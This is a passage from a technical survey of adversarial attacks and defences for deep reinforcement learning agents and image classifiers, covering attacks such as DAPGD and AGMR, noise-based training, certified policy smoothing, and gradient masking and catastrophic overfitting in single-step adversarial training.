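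Like MAD's objective, the Bhattacharyya distance has zero gradient at the clean observation, and DAPGD starts from a point with a little random noise added. For two normal distributions with the same covariance, the Bhattacharyya distance is one quarter of the KL divergence. The signs of the two gradients then agree everywhere, so PGD would follow the same path for both objectives if it used the same starting point and steps. DAPGD can differ from such a KL-based search only where the perturbation also changes the policy's covariance, or where the policy isn't normal.

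Duan and colleagues compared DAPGD with TPGD, a version of PGD that maximises the KL divergence, but not with MAD. After 50 steps on undefended agents, the two attacks reduced reward by similar amounts on two of the three tasks. In a task where a vehicle drives to a goal, the average reward fell from 26.0 to 20.3 under TPGD and to 20.1 under DAPGD. In a circling task, it fell from 42.1 to 33.9 under TPGD and to 33.4 under DAPGD. The gain over attacks on sampled actions seems to come mostly from using the whole action distribution, and less from the choice of distance measure.

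A second attack from 2025 changes where the attacker spends the budget. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks*, argue that a perturbation of equal size on every input value wastes effort when only a few, such as certain joint angles, matter to the task. Their robot, a simulated four-legged ANYmal, observes 34 values, including its height, orientation, speed, and the angles and velocities of its joints. The attack, AGMR, uses the perturbation

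$$\eta = \varepsilon\, M_{\text{soft}}(x) \odot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla J(x', a)\big), \qquad M_{\text{soft}} = \beta M + (1-\beta)(1-M)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and $x'$ is the observation with a little random noise. A neural network produces the mask $M$, which marks each input value as critical (1) or redundant (0). Critical values change by $\beta\varepsilon$ and redundant ones by $(1-\beta)\varepsilon$. The attacker trains the mask network by reinforcement learning to lower the robot's return over whole episodes, so AGMR takes account of later consequences that the other objectives in this section ignore.

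AGMR's lengthy search takes place beforehand, when the attacker trains the mask, and the attack computes only one gradient per observation while the robot walks. The formula for $\beta$ makes the attack less selective than the paper suggests. $\beta$ is the sigmoid of the critical values' share of the average gradient size. That share lies between 0 and 1, so $\beta$ lies between 0.5 and about 0.73 and cannot approach 1, as the paper claims it can. Redundant values therefore still receive at least 27% of the budget $\varepsilon$, and no value receives all of it. AGMR nevertheless lowered the average reward on flat ground from 0.975 to 0.623, while the strongest of the other attacks lowered it to 0.777. Each average covers ten episodes, and rewards varied widely between episodes.

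"Gradient-masked" in the paper's title refers to the mask $M$, which scales the attacker's gradient signs. The similar term "gradient masking" means that the attacked network's gradients mislead the attacker even though harmful perturbations exist within the budget.

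## Re-training on random noise

Kos and Song made their Pong agent harder to fool with FGSM by re-training it on random noise. This probably worked because a network that performs well under strong noise tends to have smaller gradients, and FGSM relies on large ones. But random noise almost never produces the coordinated pixel changes that an iterative attack searches for, so re-training on noise can leave those changes just as harmful as before.

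### How rarely noise points in a harmful direction

Take again a linear score $g(x) = w^\top x$ that separates "up" from "down", with $d$ input values. FGSM shifts this score by $\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$. Now suppose that noise changes each input value by an independent amount, drawn uniformly between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. Each change has mean zero and variance $\varepsilon^2/3$, so the shift in the score has mean zero and standard deviation $\varepsilon\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2/3}$. The ratio of the FGSM shift to this standard deviation is

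$$\frac{\varepsilon\sum_i |w_i|}{\varepsilon\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2/3}} = \sqrt{3}\,\frac{\|w\|_1}{\|w\|_2},$$

which equals $\sqrt{3d}$ if all the weights have the same size. That is about 73 for a 42×42 frame and 291 for four 84×84 frames. On the smaller input, even a tenth of the FGSM shift is 7.3 standard deviations, which noise reaches less than once in a trillion frames. For the noise to have a typical effect as large as that of FGSM at 0.001, its range would have to be about ±0.073.

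The calculation assumes a linear score, independent noise and weights of equal size. Unequal weights lower the ratio. For the 42×42 frame, it is about 58 if the weights are normally distributed, 17 if only 100 pixels matter, all equally, and $\sqrt{3}$ if a single pixel determines the action.

Kos and Song's noise brightened each pixel by $\beta/2$ on average, which accounts for three quarters of the mean squared change. At $\beta = 0.05$, where their agent's play collapsed, the average brightening is 0.025 per pixel. If the weights are equal in magnitude, with 52% positive and 48% negative, this brightening alone shifts the score as much as FGSM does when it changes each pixel by 0.001. The collapse may therefore reflect the agent's sensitivity to brightness more than to random noise.

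In a nonlinear network, the gradient at the current observation replaces $w$, and the ratio holds only while that gradient stays roughly constant across the budget. Where it doesn't, FGSM may do much less damage than the formula predicts, but noise does not necessarily do more. In the previous section's two-coordinate example, where $L = u_1 + 0.5u_2 - 1.5u_1u_2$ and the action changes above $L = 1$, about 6.5% of uniform draws from the permitted square change the action. If the loss is instead the average of $L$ over 882 separate pairs of pixels, enough to fill a 42×42 frame, it has mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.027 under noise, so the threshold is 36 standard deviations away. FGSM still ends at a loss of 0, and PGD still reaches 2. An agent with this loss would withstand noise and FGSM at the full budget but not PGD.

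### What training on noise penalises

A second-order Taylor expansion shows how noise changes the training objective. Let $\ell$ be the training loss, and let the noise $\eta$ have independent entries with mean zero and variance $s^2$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(x+\eta)] \approx \ell(x) + \nabla\ell(x)^\top\mathbb{E}[\eta] + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}[\eta^\top H\eta] = \ell(x) + \frac{s^2}{2}\sum_i \frac{\partial^2 \ell}{\partial x_i^2}$$

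where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. The slope term vanishes because the noise moves each input value up as often as down. The remaining sum is $d$ times the average curvature of the loss over all directions. Training on noise therefore penalises average curvature.

An attacker instead looks for the worst direction. A small perturbation can add at most about $\varepsilon\sum_i|\partial\ell/\partial x_i|$ to the loss, an amount that depends on the slope. A loss with zero average curvature can still be steep, and it can curve sharply upwards in one direction if it curves downwards in others. In the example with pairs of pixels, all the second derivatives in the sum are zero, so zero-mean noise adds nothing to the expected loss, but PGD can still raise the loss to twice the threshold.

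Noise can still help against FGSM because the usual loss is a curved function of the score. Suppose that there are two actions, that $g$ is now the log-odds of the better one, and that $p$ is its probability. With $\ell = -\log p$, the chain rule gives

$$\sum_i \frac{\partial^2 \ell}{\partial x_i^2} = p(1-p)\,\|\nabla g\|_2^2 - (1-p)\sum_i\frac{\partial^2 g}{\partial x_i^2}$$

The first term on the right penalises large gradients of the score. To first order, FGSM shifts the score by $\varepsilon\|\nabla g\|_1$, which is at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}\,\|\nabla g\|_2$, so training that shrinks the gradient limits this shift. It also protects against PGD where the score is close to linear within the perturbation budget.

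However, the penalty shrinks as the agent becomes confident. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when the two actions are equally likely and about 0.01 when the agent prefers one with 99% probability. For a linear score with weights of ±0.5 on a 42×42 frame and $p = 0.99$, zero-mean noise of up to ±0.05 adds about 0.002 to the expected loss. FGSM adds 0.014, about seven times as much, with a perturbation of 0.001, one-fiftieth of the noise's maximum.

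Reinforcement learning has no fixed labels, so the effect on the agent's reward matters more than the effect on this loss. If the agent receives a noisy observation once, the expected value of its action is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_a \pi(a \mid x+\eta)\,Q(s,a)\Big] \approx \sum_a \pi(a \mid x)\,Q(s,a) + \frac{s^2}{2}\sum_a Q(s,a)\sum_i\frac{\partial^2\pi(a \mid x)}{\partial x_i^2}$$

When all actions are worth the same, the last term is zero, because the action probabilities always add up to 1. In Pong, the actions are worth nearly the same while the ball is moving away. Noise then barely lowers the agent's return, and re-training does little to smooth the policy there. If the choice of action mattered little in the frame Kos and Song mapped, this could help explain why their action map stayed fragmented after re-training on noise while the returns under FGSM improved.

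These expansions hold for small noise, so they are only a guide at $\beta = 0.1$. Kos and Song's noise had a positive mean, so the slope term also remains, as $\frac{\beta}{2}\sum_i \partial\ell/\partial x_i$. It penalises a loss that rises when the whole picture gets brighter, which is only one direction out of 1,764.

### Noise in the network's weights

Noise can also mean random changes to the network's weights, which some agents use for exploration. A DQN usually explores by taking a random action with a small probability, a rule called ε-greedy (this ε is not the perturbation budget). NoisyNet, which Meire Fortunato and colleagues introduced in 2017, replaces this rule by making each weight in the network's fully connected layers $\mu + \sigma\xi$, where the agent learns $\mu$ and $\sigma$ and keeps redrawing the random number $\xi$. The agent tries different actions because its network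 keeps changing slightly, while its observations stay clean.

In *Mitigation of Policy Manipulation Attacks on Deep Q-Networks with Parameter-Space Noise*, Behzadan and Munir (2018) tested whether this also protects against attacks. They trained two ordinary DQNs and two NoisyNets on each of three Atari games (Enduro, Assault and one they call "Blackout", presumably Breakout). FGSM with a limit of 1/255 harmed the NoisyNets less than the ordinary DQNs in all three games, in both white-box and black-box attacks. They suggested that random weights make perturbations computed on a replica of the network less likely to work on the target.

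In their earlier paper, *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger*, Behzadan and Munir trained ε-greedy and NoisyNet agents on Breakout and Pong under FGSM perturbations, then attacked every frame with a limit of 0.004, about 1/255. There, however, the ε-greedy agents did better in every case. Behzadan and Munir tentatively suggested that these agents took longer to recover during training and so learned from a wider variety of perturbed observations. Both papers present their results only as plots, and neither includes an iterative attack. Together they do not establish that weight noise protects an agent even against FGSM.

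### A random first layer

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Network Randomization*, changed the observations much more drastically. They wanted agents to cope with colours and textures not seen in training, so they passed each picture through a random convolutional layer before the policy received it. The layer computes each new pixel from a 3×3 neighbourhood with random weights, which alters colours and textures across the whole picture but largely preserves shapes. They redrew the weights at every training iteration and left the picture unchanged with a probability of 0.1. An additional loss term trained the network to represent the altered and original pictures similarly. At test time, the agent averaged its action probabilities over ten random versions of each observation.

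Lee and colleagues expected this variety to help against attacks too. They compared their agents with ordinary PPO agents under FGSM at $\varepsilon = 0.01$ in the training environments. In CoinRun, a platform game, the score is the percentage of levels in which the agent reaches a coin. In DeepMind Lab, a 3D maze, it is the total reward.

| Environment | Agent | No attack | FGSM | Relative loss |
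|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun, one level | PPO | 100 | 61.5 | 38.5% |
| CoinRun, one level | PPO with random layer | 100 | 88.0 | 12.0% |
| CoinRun, 500 levels | PPO | 96.2 | 77.4 | 19.5% |
| CoinRun, 500 levels | PPO with random layer | 99.6 | 84.4 | 15.3% |
| DeepMind Lab | PPO | 352.5 | 163.5 | 53.6% |
| DeepMind Lab | PPO with random layer | 368.0 | 184.0 | 50.0% |

The random layer made a large difference only for the agent trained on a single CoinRun level. With 500 levels, the gain was about four percentage points, perhaps because the levels already provided much of the variety. In DeepMind Lab, both agents lost about half their reward.

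Lee and colleagues ran only one attack, FGSM. It is a weak test of an agent that randomly redraws its first layer before acting, because a gradient computed through one draw may point in the wrong direction for the next (a form of gradient masking). An attacker can instead average the gradients over many draws and repeat the step.

### Noise during play and certified returns

Noise can provide a mathematical guarantee of robustness if the agent adds it during play as well as training. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) gives such a guarantee for the return of an episode. At each step, the agent adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to its observation and acts on the result.

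The idea comes from image classification, where Jeremy Cohen and colleagues published the standard version in 2019. Adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to an image produces a distribution of inputs, and a perturbation of Euclidean length $r$ shifts that distribution by $r$. If $r$ is small compared with $\sigma$, the original and shifted distributions overlap heavily, so the network's average output cannot change much. A class that had probability $p$ before the perturbation has probability at least $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - r/\sigma)$ after it, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

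An agent's attacker can adapt during the episode, which breaks the classifier proof. The agent's action at one step may reveal something about the noise it drew, and the attacker can use this to choose the next perturbation. The perturbed observations, taken together, then no longer form a shifted Gaussian cloud. Kumar and colleagues proved that such an attacker can do no better, in the worst case, than one who spends the entire budget on a single input value at the first step. The formula therefore survives:

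$$\Pr[\text{return} \ge c \text{ under attack}] \ge \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - B/\sigma\big), \qquad B \ge \sqrt{\sum_t\|\eta_t\|_2^2}$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the return is at least $c$ with the noise but no attack, $\eta_t$ is now the attacker's perturbation at step $t$, and $B$ is a budget for the whole episode. If $p = 0.99$, the guaranteed probability is 0.91 for $B = \sigma$, 0.63 for $B = 2\sigma$ and 0.25 for $B = 3\sigma$.

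The guarantee covers every attack within this budget, including iterative attacks and attacks that concentrate their changes on critical moments. It bounds the return, so individual actions may still change. However, a small change to every pixel of every frame uses up a lot of the budget. One round of Pong takes about 100 steps, and each new frame has 84×84 pixels, so FGSM at 0.001 on every frame has a total length of $0.001\sqrt{100 \times 7{,}056}$, or 0.84. With $\sigma = 0.2$, a fifth of the range from black to white, an agent that wins 99% of rounds under noise is guaranteed to win at least 3% under this attack. Its actual win rate may be far higher, since the bound allows for the worst possible game and policy.

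Noise during training cannot provide this guarantee by itself. Without noise during play, the clean and perturbed observations are separate points with no overlap, and the theorem does not limit how differently the network acts on them. Training on noise is meant to raise $p$ by teaching the agent to play well under the noise it will face. Kos and Song evaluated their re-trained agents under FGSM without adding noise, so no certificate of this kind applies to those agents.

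Continuing to add uniform noise after re-training would hardly have helped. If FGSM moves each of 1,764 pixels by 0.001 and the noise has a range of 0.1, the regions containing the noisy versions of the original and attacked frames share only $0.99^{1764}$ of their volume, or about two parts in 100 million. With Gaussian noise of the same standard deviation, an action with a probability of 99% on the original frame would still have a probability of at least 81% on the attacked frame.

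To estimate $p$, Kumar and colleagues played 10,000 episodes for each certificate, which holds with 95% confidence. At the speeds they report, this takes just over an hour for one-round Pong on a single graphics card. They certified DQN agents on one-round Pong, a shortened version of the Atari game Freeway, and CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart), and they certified an agent with continuous actions on Mountain Car. On Pong and CartPole, the smoothed agents' guaranteed average return was higher than the measured return of undefended agents under an iterative attack.

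Kumar and colleagues also attacked the smoothed agents, averaging the network's outputs over 128 noise draws to compute each gradient. The agents did much better than their certificates guaranteed, which could mean the certificates are loose or the attack was weak. A smoothed agent chooses each action from a single noise draw, so a perturbation that works on average may fail on that draw.

The certificate was too weak to be useful for a full game of Pong. It assumes that, in the worst case, one early perturbation can spoil all later rewards, but successive rounds of Pong barely affect one another. Disrupting every round requires a total attack budget that grows with the square root of the number of rounds, while the noise the agent can tolerate stays the same.

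Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *CAMP in the Odyssey*, tried to improve the certificates through training. They criticise plain Gaussian noise training because it does not directly maximise the certified radius, the largest budget at which a chosen return stays guaranteed. Their method, CAMP, adds a loss term that favours a larger radius at each step. Because this term can interfere with learning $Q$ estimates, a second network learns them in the usual way, and the main network imitates its choice of actions. For agents with discrete actions, they report up to twice the certified return of the baselines. They still train with the same noise they use during play.

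An agent can also average over many noisy copies of an observation before each action. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) describes how CROP, a 2022 framework, averages $Q$ estimates this way. Averaging limits how fast the estimates can change with the input, so the gap between the averaged estimates for the two best actions gives a radius around the observation within which the agent's choice stays the same.

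Li and colleagues certify a risk-averse measure of return, which counts bad episodes more heavily. On two control tasks and a machine-replacement problem, risk-averse training generally raised the certified values, but too much risk aversion lowered them again. Their method covers $\ell_p$ budgets only for finite $p$, so it does not directly cover the $\ell_\infty$ limit used by FGSM and PGD. It also assumes that the attacker perturbs only the initial state. Kumar and colleagues proved that this is the worst case for Gaussian noise and an $\ell_2$ budget, but Li and colleagues assume it for other norms too.

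## Re-training on single-step attacks

Random noise rarely points in a harmful direction, but FGSM computes one, so re-training on FGSM exposes the agent to the kind of observation an attacker would give it. FGSM computes this direction from the gradient of the network being trained, which changes with every weight update. Re-training may make the network robust, or it may make the gradient so misleading that FGSM no longer finds harmful perturbations. The agent scores well against FGSM in both cases, so a stronger attack is needed to distinguish them. Nearly all the evidence on when each case occurs comes from image classifiers.

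### A minimum over weights of a maximum over perturbations

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* formulates adversarial training as

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\eta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} J(\theta,\,x+\eta,\,y)\Big]$$

The attacker solves the inner problem for fixed weights $\theta$, and the trainer then adjusts the weights to lower the loss. With an exact inner maximum, a loss close to zero would mean that no perturbation within the budget does much harm to the training images. Computing that maximum is infeasible for large networks, so the trainer uses an attack to approximate it. With FGSM, the objective becomes

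$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[J\big(\theta,\ x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y)),\ y\big)\Big]$$

When an agent is re-trained on FGSM, its weights also determine the perturbation. The loss under FGSM is at most the maximum loss over all permitted perturbations, so even when it is low, another perturbation could cause a much higher loss. The set of permitted perturbations of a 42×42 image has $2^{1764}$ corners, and the training loss is computed at only one of them.

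Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, pointed out that a sufficiently flexible network can minimise the FGSM objective in two very different ways. In the *robust solution*, no perturbation within the budget causes a high loss:

$$J(\theta,x+\eta_{\text{FGSM}},y)\ \approx\ \max_{\|\eta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}J(\theta,x+\eta,y)\ \approx\ 0$$

In the *masked solution*, harmful perturbations remain, but the loss is so curved near the input that a linear approximation doesn't lead to them:

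$$J(\theta,x+\eta_{\text{FGSM}},y)\ \ll\ \max_{\|\eta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}J(\theta,x+\eta,y)$$

A simple example of a masked solution has loss $4ht(1-t)$, where $t$ is the fraction of the budget that the attacker uses in FGSM's direction. The loss rises at $t=0$, so FGSM takes the full step to $t=1$, where the loss is zero again. The loss peaks at $t=1/2$ with value $h$, which can be arbitrarily large. PGD with steps of a quarter of the budget reaches this peak in two steps. FGSM fails in the same way on the two-coordinate example used earlier to explain PGD.

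Gradient descent can reach the masked solution indirectly. The sign function is flat except where it jumps, so each weight update treats the current perturbation as fixed and lowers the loss at that one point. If the update also flips some of the signs of the input gradient, FGSM produces a different perturbation at the next step. The objective does not penalise this change, even if the new perturbation is much weaker.

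### Evidence that training weakens the attack

Tramèr and colleagues tested whether the ImageNet classifier that Kurakin and colleagues had trained on a single-step attack had learned the masked solution. The attack is a variant of FGSM that pushes the image towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. On an ordinary Inception v3 network, the single-step attack produced 19% of the loss that an iterative attack did, but on the adversarially trained version it produced only 7%. (The paper gives the first figure as "within 19% of the optimum loss", but its conclusion makes sense only if both figures are ratios.) The average cosine similarity between single-step and iterative perturbations fell from 0.13 to 0.02.

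The trained network's loss was steeper near the images than the ordinary network's, with an average gradient norm of 0.17 compared with 0.10, so a tiny change could still raise the loss quickly. But the direction of that rise poorly predicted the loss further away.

Tramèr and colleagues then computed perturbations on one network and tested them on another. The trained network had an error rate of 26.6% on single-step perturbations computed on itself and 36.3% on those computed on an undefended Inception v4. The ordinary Inception v3, by contrast, was most vulnerable to its own perturbations, with an error rate of 69.6% against at most 43.8% for transferred ones. Perturbations computed on the trained network were also weaker than most others against undefended networks. Training had therefore weakened the attack as well as making the network more resistant to it.

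Ensemble adversarial training adds perturbations from other, fixed networks to the training data. The network being trained cannot weaken these perturbations by changing its own gradient. The method greatly improved robustness to transferred attacks, but its theoretical guarantee covers only future black-box attacks that are not much stronger on average than those used in training.

### Gradient masking and catastrophic overfitting

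A network has *gradient masking* when harmful perturbations exist within the budget but an attack fails to find them because the network's gradients are misleading. Masking depends on the attack, since a network can be masked against FGSM but not PGD, or against PGD but not a gradient-free attack. An undefended network is usually vulnerable but not masked, because following its gradients leads directly to harmful perturbations.

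In *catastrophic overfitting*, a model's robustness to iterative attacks suddenly collapses during single-step training, while its robustness to the single-step attack stays high or rises. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) named it in *Fast Is Better Than Free*. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, defines it as occurring when accuracy under ten-step PGD falls by more than 30 percentage points in one epoch (one pass through the training images) and stays below 10% for the next three epochs, while accuracy under FGSM stays above 30%.

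Catastrophic overfitting produces a masked network, but a network can also be masked without having collapsed during training. For example, a classifier that redraws a random layer for every input can mislead an attacker from the start. Researchers also distinguish the sudden collapse of catastrophic overfitting from robust overfitting, which *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) describes as a gradual decline in robust accuracy.

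### What happens during the collapse

Wong and colleagues trained classifiers with a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32 colour images in ten classes. They tested the classifiers with 50 steps of PGD and ten random restarts.

| Training | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the clean image | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| The same, with early stopping | 71.14% | 38.86% |
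| FGSM from a random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| The same, with early stopping | 70.93% | 40.38% |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% |

Clean accuracy does not show whether a network has collapsed, since the two networks with no robustness left are among the most accurate on clean images. FGSM accuracy does not show it either, because it can rise sharply during the collapse and even exceed clean accuracy, as Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) note in *SORA*.

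Pan repeated FGSM training on CIFAR-10 with frequent checkpoints. In one run, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch. In a run with checkpoints every 100 batches, it fell from 44% to 11% between two checkpoints, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Over the same interval, the cosine similarity between the FGSM and PGD attack directions fell from 0.82 to zero.

A weak iterative attack can fail to reveal the collapse. Pan found that accuracy under three PGD steps of 2/255 rose to 86% while ten-step PGD defeated the network. Three such steps can change an input value by at most 6/255, less than the budget allows.

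The shape of the loss helps explain this. Teymourian and colleagues took a network that had collapsed during training at 8/255 and attacked it with FGSM at other magnitudes. Its accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255 but stayed high at 6/255. They call this *epsilon overfitting*, meaning that the network classifies correctly at the distance used in training but fails at smaller distances, as in the parabola above. Wong and colleagues had noticed a related pattern in PGD perturbations, which tended to lie between the clean image and the edge of the budget for collapsed networks but mostly near the edge for robust ones.

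*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that, even before the collapse, a few training perturbations lower the loss, although the attack is supposed to raise it. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares catastrophic overfitting to a backdoor, in which a network learns to respond to a hidden trigger in its input.

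Pan looked for the cause of the collapse in the network's weights. He kept a running average of them and moved the weights in a straight line from this average to the collapsed network. The training loss varied by no more than 7.5% along this line, but accuracy under ten-step PGD fell by 69–77% of its value. The training loss therefore differs little between the robust averaged network and the collapsed one, so gradient descent does little to move the weights back.

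### Remedies and their limits

Wong and colleagues addressed this collapse by starting each training perturbation at a random point within the budget, taking one FGSM step from there, and clipping the result. With a step equal to the budget, half of the input values on average end up at the edge of the budget, and the rest spread evenly between the clean value and the edge. The network therefore trains on smaller changes to individual values that plain FGSM never produces. With a step of twice the budget, every value ends up at the edge wherever it started, and the collapse returns, as the table shows.

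Robustness depends on the kind of random start. Tramèr and colleagues had moved every value up or down by half the budget before an FGSM step of the same size, so each value ended up either unchanged or at the edge of the budget. Wong and colleagues compared this older version with the new one on handwritten digits, using ten random seeds for each. Robust accuracy averaged 34.6% for the older version (standard deviation 36.1 percentage points) and 86.2% for the new one (standard deviation 0.75 points). The older version varied so much between seeds that results from one training run would have been almost uninformative.

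Single-step training can produce a robust network. Wong and colleagues tested small digit classifiers with exact verification, which checks whether any perturbation within a budget can change the prediction. At a budget of 0.1, they verified 96.8% of the images for the FGSM-trained network and 96.7% for the PGD-trained one. Gradient masking cannot produce this result, because exact verification does not rely on an attack.

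Random starts don't remove the underlying problem, however. Maksym Andriushchenko and Nicolas Flammarion argued in 2020 that random starts help mainly by shortening the perturbation, and that the collapse returns at larger budgets. In a quadratic approximation, the gradient at $x+\eta$ is $\nabla J + H\eta$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. The second term grows with $\eta$, so a large enough budget can reverse the gradient signs that FGSM relies on. In the two-coordinate example, FGSM finds the best perturbation if the budget is less than a third of its original size.

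Andriushchenko and Flammarion therefore proposed a penalty on changes in the gradient's direction, called GradAlign:

$$\Omega = 1-\cos\big(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y),\ \nabla_x J(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)$$

with $\eta$ drawn at random from the budget. It is zero if the two gradients point the same way and 2 if they are opposed. This targets the curvature on which the masked solution depends, but computing the penalty makes training slower.

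Early stopping can only recover the network as it was before the collapse. Wong and colleagues ran five-step PGD on a small batch of training images after each epoch and stopped training when accuracy dropped suddenly. In the table, this kept robust accuracy at about 39–40%, but clean accuracy was about 14 percentage points lower than with random starts because training ended early.

Newer methods adjust the perturbation as training goes on. Teymourian and colleagues use the gradient $g$ at the starting point and the gradient $g'$ after a step of size $\alpha$ in the direction $p=\mathrm{sign}(g)$. If the loss is quadratic and curves downwards along $p$, it peaks at

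$$\alpha^* = \frac{\alpha}{1-p^\top g'/\|g\|_1}$$

For the parabola above, the slope after a full step is the negative of the initial slope, so the formula gives half a step, which is where the peak lies. Their method, SORA, uses a fixed constant in the numerator, averages the ratio over previous batches, and draws a random step size between zero and the estimated optimum for each input value. Ordinary training already provides both gradients. The angle between them also gives an early warning. In one FGSM run, it began to change about 50 batches before FGSM and PGD accuracy visibly diverged.

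Older remedies can fail on a harder image set even when the attack budget is no larger. Two such remedies are N-FGSM, which uses stronger random starts without clipping, and AAER, which penalises training perturbations that lower the loss. On PathMNIST, a set of microscope images of tissue with fine textures and similar-looking classes, both kept only about 1.9% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, while SORA kept 35.5%. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, they kept 15.5% and 17.2%, and SORA kept 18.6%. SORA also trains on perturbations that can exceed the test budget, and its accuracy on PathMNIST fell when the step was clamped, so its advantage comes partly from stronger training perturbations.

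AutoAttack is a fixed sequence of four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adapt their step size: APGD-CE raises the usual loss, and APGD-T aims for particular wrong classes. FAB-T looks for the smallest successful perturbation, and Square searches at random without gradients. Pan compares 19 existing single-step and other fast methods under this sequence, all with a budget of 8/255. Some of the results are:

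| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.3% | 16.6% | 14.9% |
| FGSM from a random start | 43.1% | 21.4% | 16.3% |
| GradAlign | 48.0% | 25.4% | 17.9% |
| NuAT | 50.1% | 14.4% | 10.2% |
| LIET | 50.0% | 26.6% | 19.9% |
| Pan's method | 50.5% | 27.2% | 20.5% |
| PGD with averaged weights | 50.5% | 26.9% | 19.8% |

For these figures, each run kept the checkpoint with the best accuracy under ten-step PGD on separate validation images. This is a form of early stopping, and it is why plain FGSM does not score zero. NuAT, which penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and perturbed images, does very well on CIFAR-10 but falls below plain FGSM on the two harder datasets.

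Pan's method adds two such output penalties and a safeguard. If validation accuracy under PGD drops more than 8 percentage points below its best value, the method resets the weights to their running average. Half of the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the reset. None of the four runs with it did, but that result is statistically compatible with a true collapse rate of up to 53%. The choice of threshold also affects the outcome. In one run, a threshold of 8 points led to a final accuracy of 50.6%, while a threshold of 10 triggered the reset an epoch later and led to 7.9%. The reset does not work for plain FGSM training, because the average weights drift along with the current ones.

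### Signs of masking

In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner published a list of warning signs, all based on the fact that an attacker with more information, more steps or a larger budget can still use any perturbation available to a weaker attacker. If the stronger attack does less harm, its search has missed a more harmful perturbation that was available to it.

One sign is that a single-step attack does more harm than an iterative one. Both attacks can choose from the same perturbations, so a well-run iterative search should do at least as much harm. But the attack itself can also be the cause, as with the noisy PGD objective in Duan and colleagues' driving experiments. Catastrophic overfitting usually doesn't show this sign, since PGD with enough steps does far more harm than FGSM.

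Another sign of misleading gradients is that black-box attacks beat white-box ones, as they did on the ImageNet classifier that Tramèr and colleagues tested. A white-box attacker could have used the same transferred perturbations, so the target's own gradients must have pointed its search in the wrong direction.

A large drop in accuracy under a stronger attack suggests the same thing. The stronger attack can use more steps, more restarts, a better loss or a gradient-free search. A moderate drop is normal, because PGD is a better optimiser than FGSM. But a fall from 86% under three steps to near zero under ten means that the three-step test gave almost no information about robustness. It is also suspicious if accuracy rises with the attacker's budget, as when accuracy under FGSM is higher at 6/255 than at 2/255.

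A network that shows none of these signs may still be vulnerable, because every attack in the test could have missed the same harmful perturbations.

### Which premises hold for an agent

An agent re-trained on FGSM, like Kos and Song's in 2017, tries to maximise

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r_t\Big],\qquad a_t\sim\pi_\theta\big(\cdot\mid x_t+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta,x_t))\big)$$

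with $J$ again the preferred-action loss. The weights determine both the policy and the perturbation, just as in a classifier. A policy can therefore earn a high return under FGSM either because it withstands harmful perturbations or because FGSM no longer finds them. This central premise carries over, but several others change.

Classifier training usually computes FGSM perturbations from the true label, so the perturbation can reveal that label to the classifier. LIET, one of the strongest methods in Pan's comparison, is designed to remove this label information. An agent's perturbation is computed only from the action its policy already prefers, so it cannot reveal a correct answer that the policy lacks. This removes one likely cause of the jump in FGSM accuracy.

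It also gives the agent another way to do well in training without becoming robust. If every training frame is perturbed, the agent never acts on clean frames, which are used only to compute the attack. Suppose that "up" is the right move in a two-action game. If the policy prefers "down" on the clean frame, FGSM would perturb the frame to make "down" less likely, and so make "up" more likely. Such an agent would play well under FGSM and badly without it, so testing it in the unperturbed game would expose the problem. The training objective allows this, though nothing suggests that it happened in 2017.

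Unlike a classifier, which trains on a fixed set of images, an agent takes actions that determine which states it visits next. This may add variety to the perturbations, much as random starts do. It may also hide a collapse, because a masked policy still plays well under FGSM and so keeps visiting the same successful states. If the agent mostly lost, its return would fall and reveal the problem. Experiments are needed to determine which effect is larger.

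A classifier's loss penalizes a wrong answer on any image, but re-training does little to make an agent either become robust or mask its gradients in frames where the choice of action hardly matters. Masking might therefore be confined to the few situations where the action matters, instead of affecting nearly all inputs as catastrophic overfitting does. A PGD test on randomly chosen frames could then miss it.

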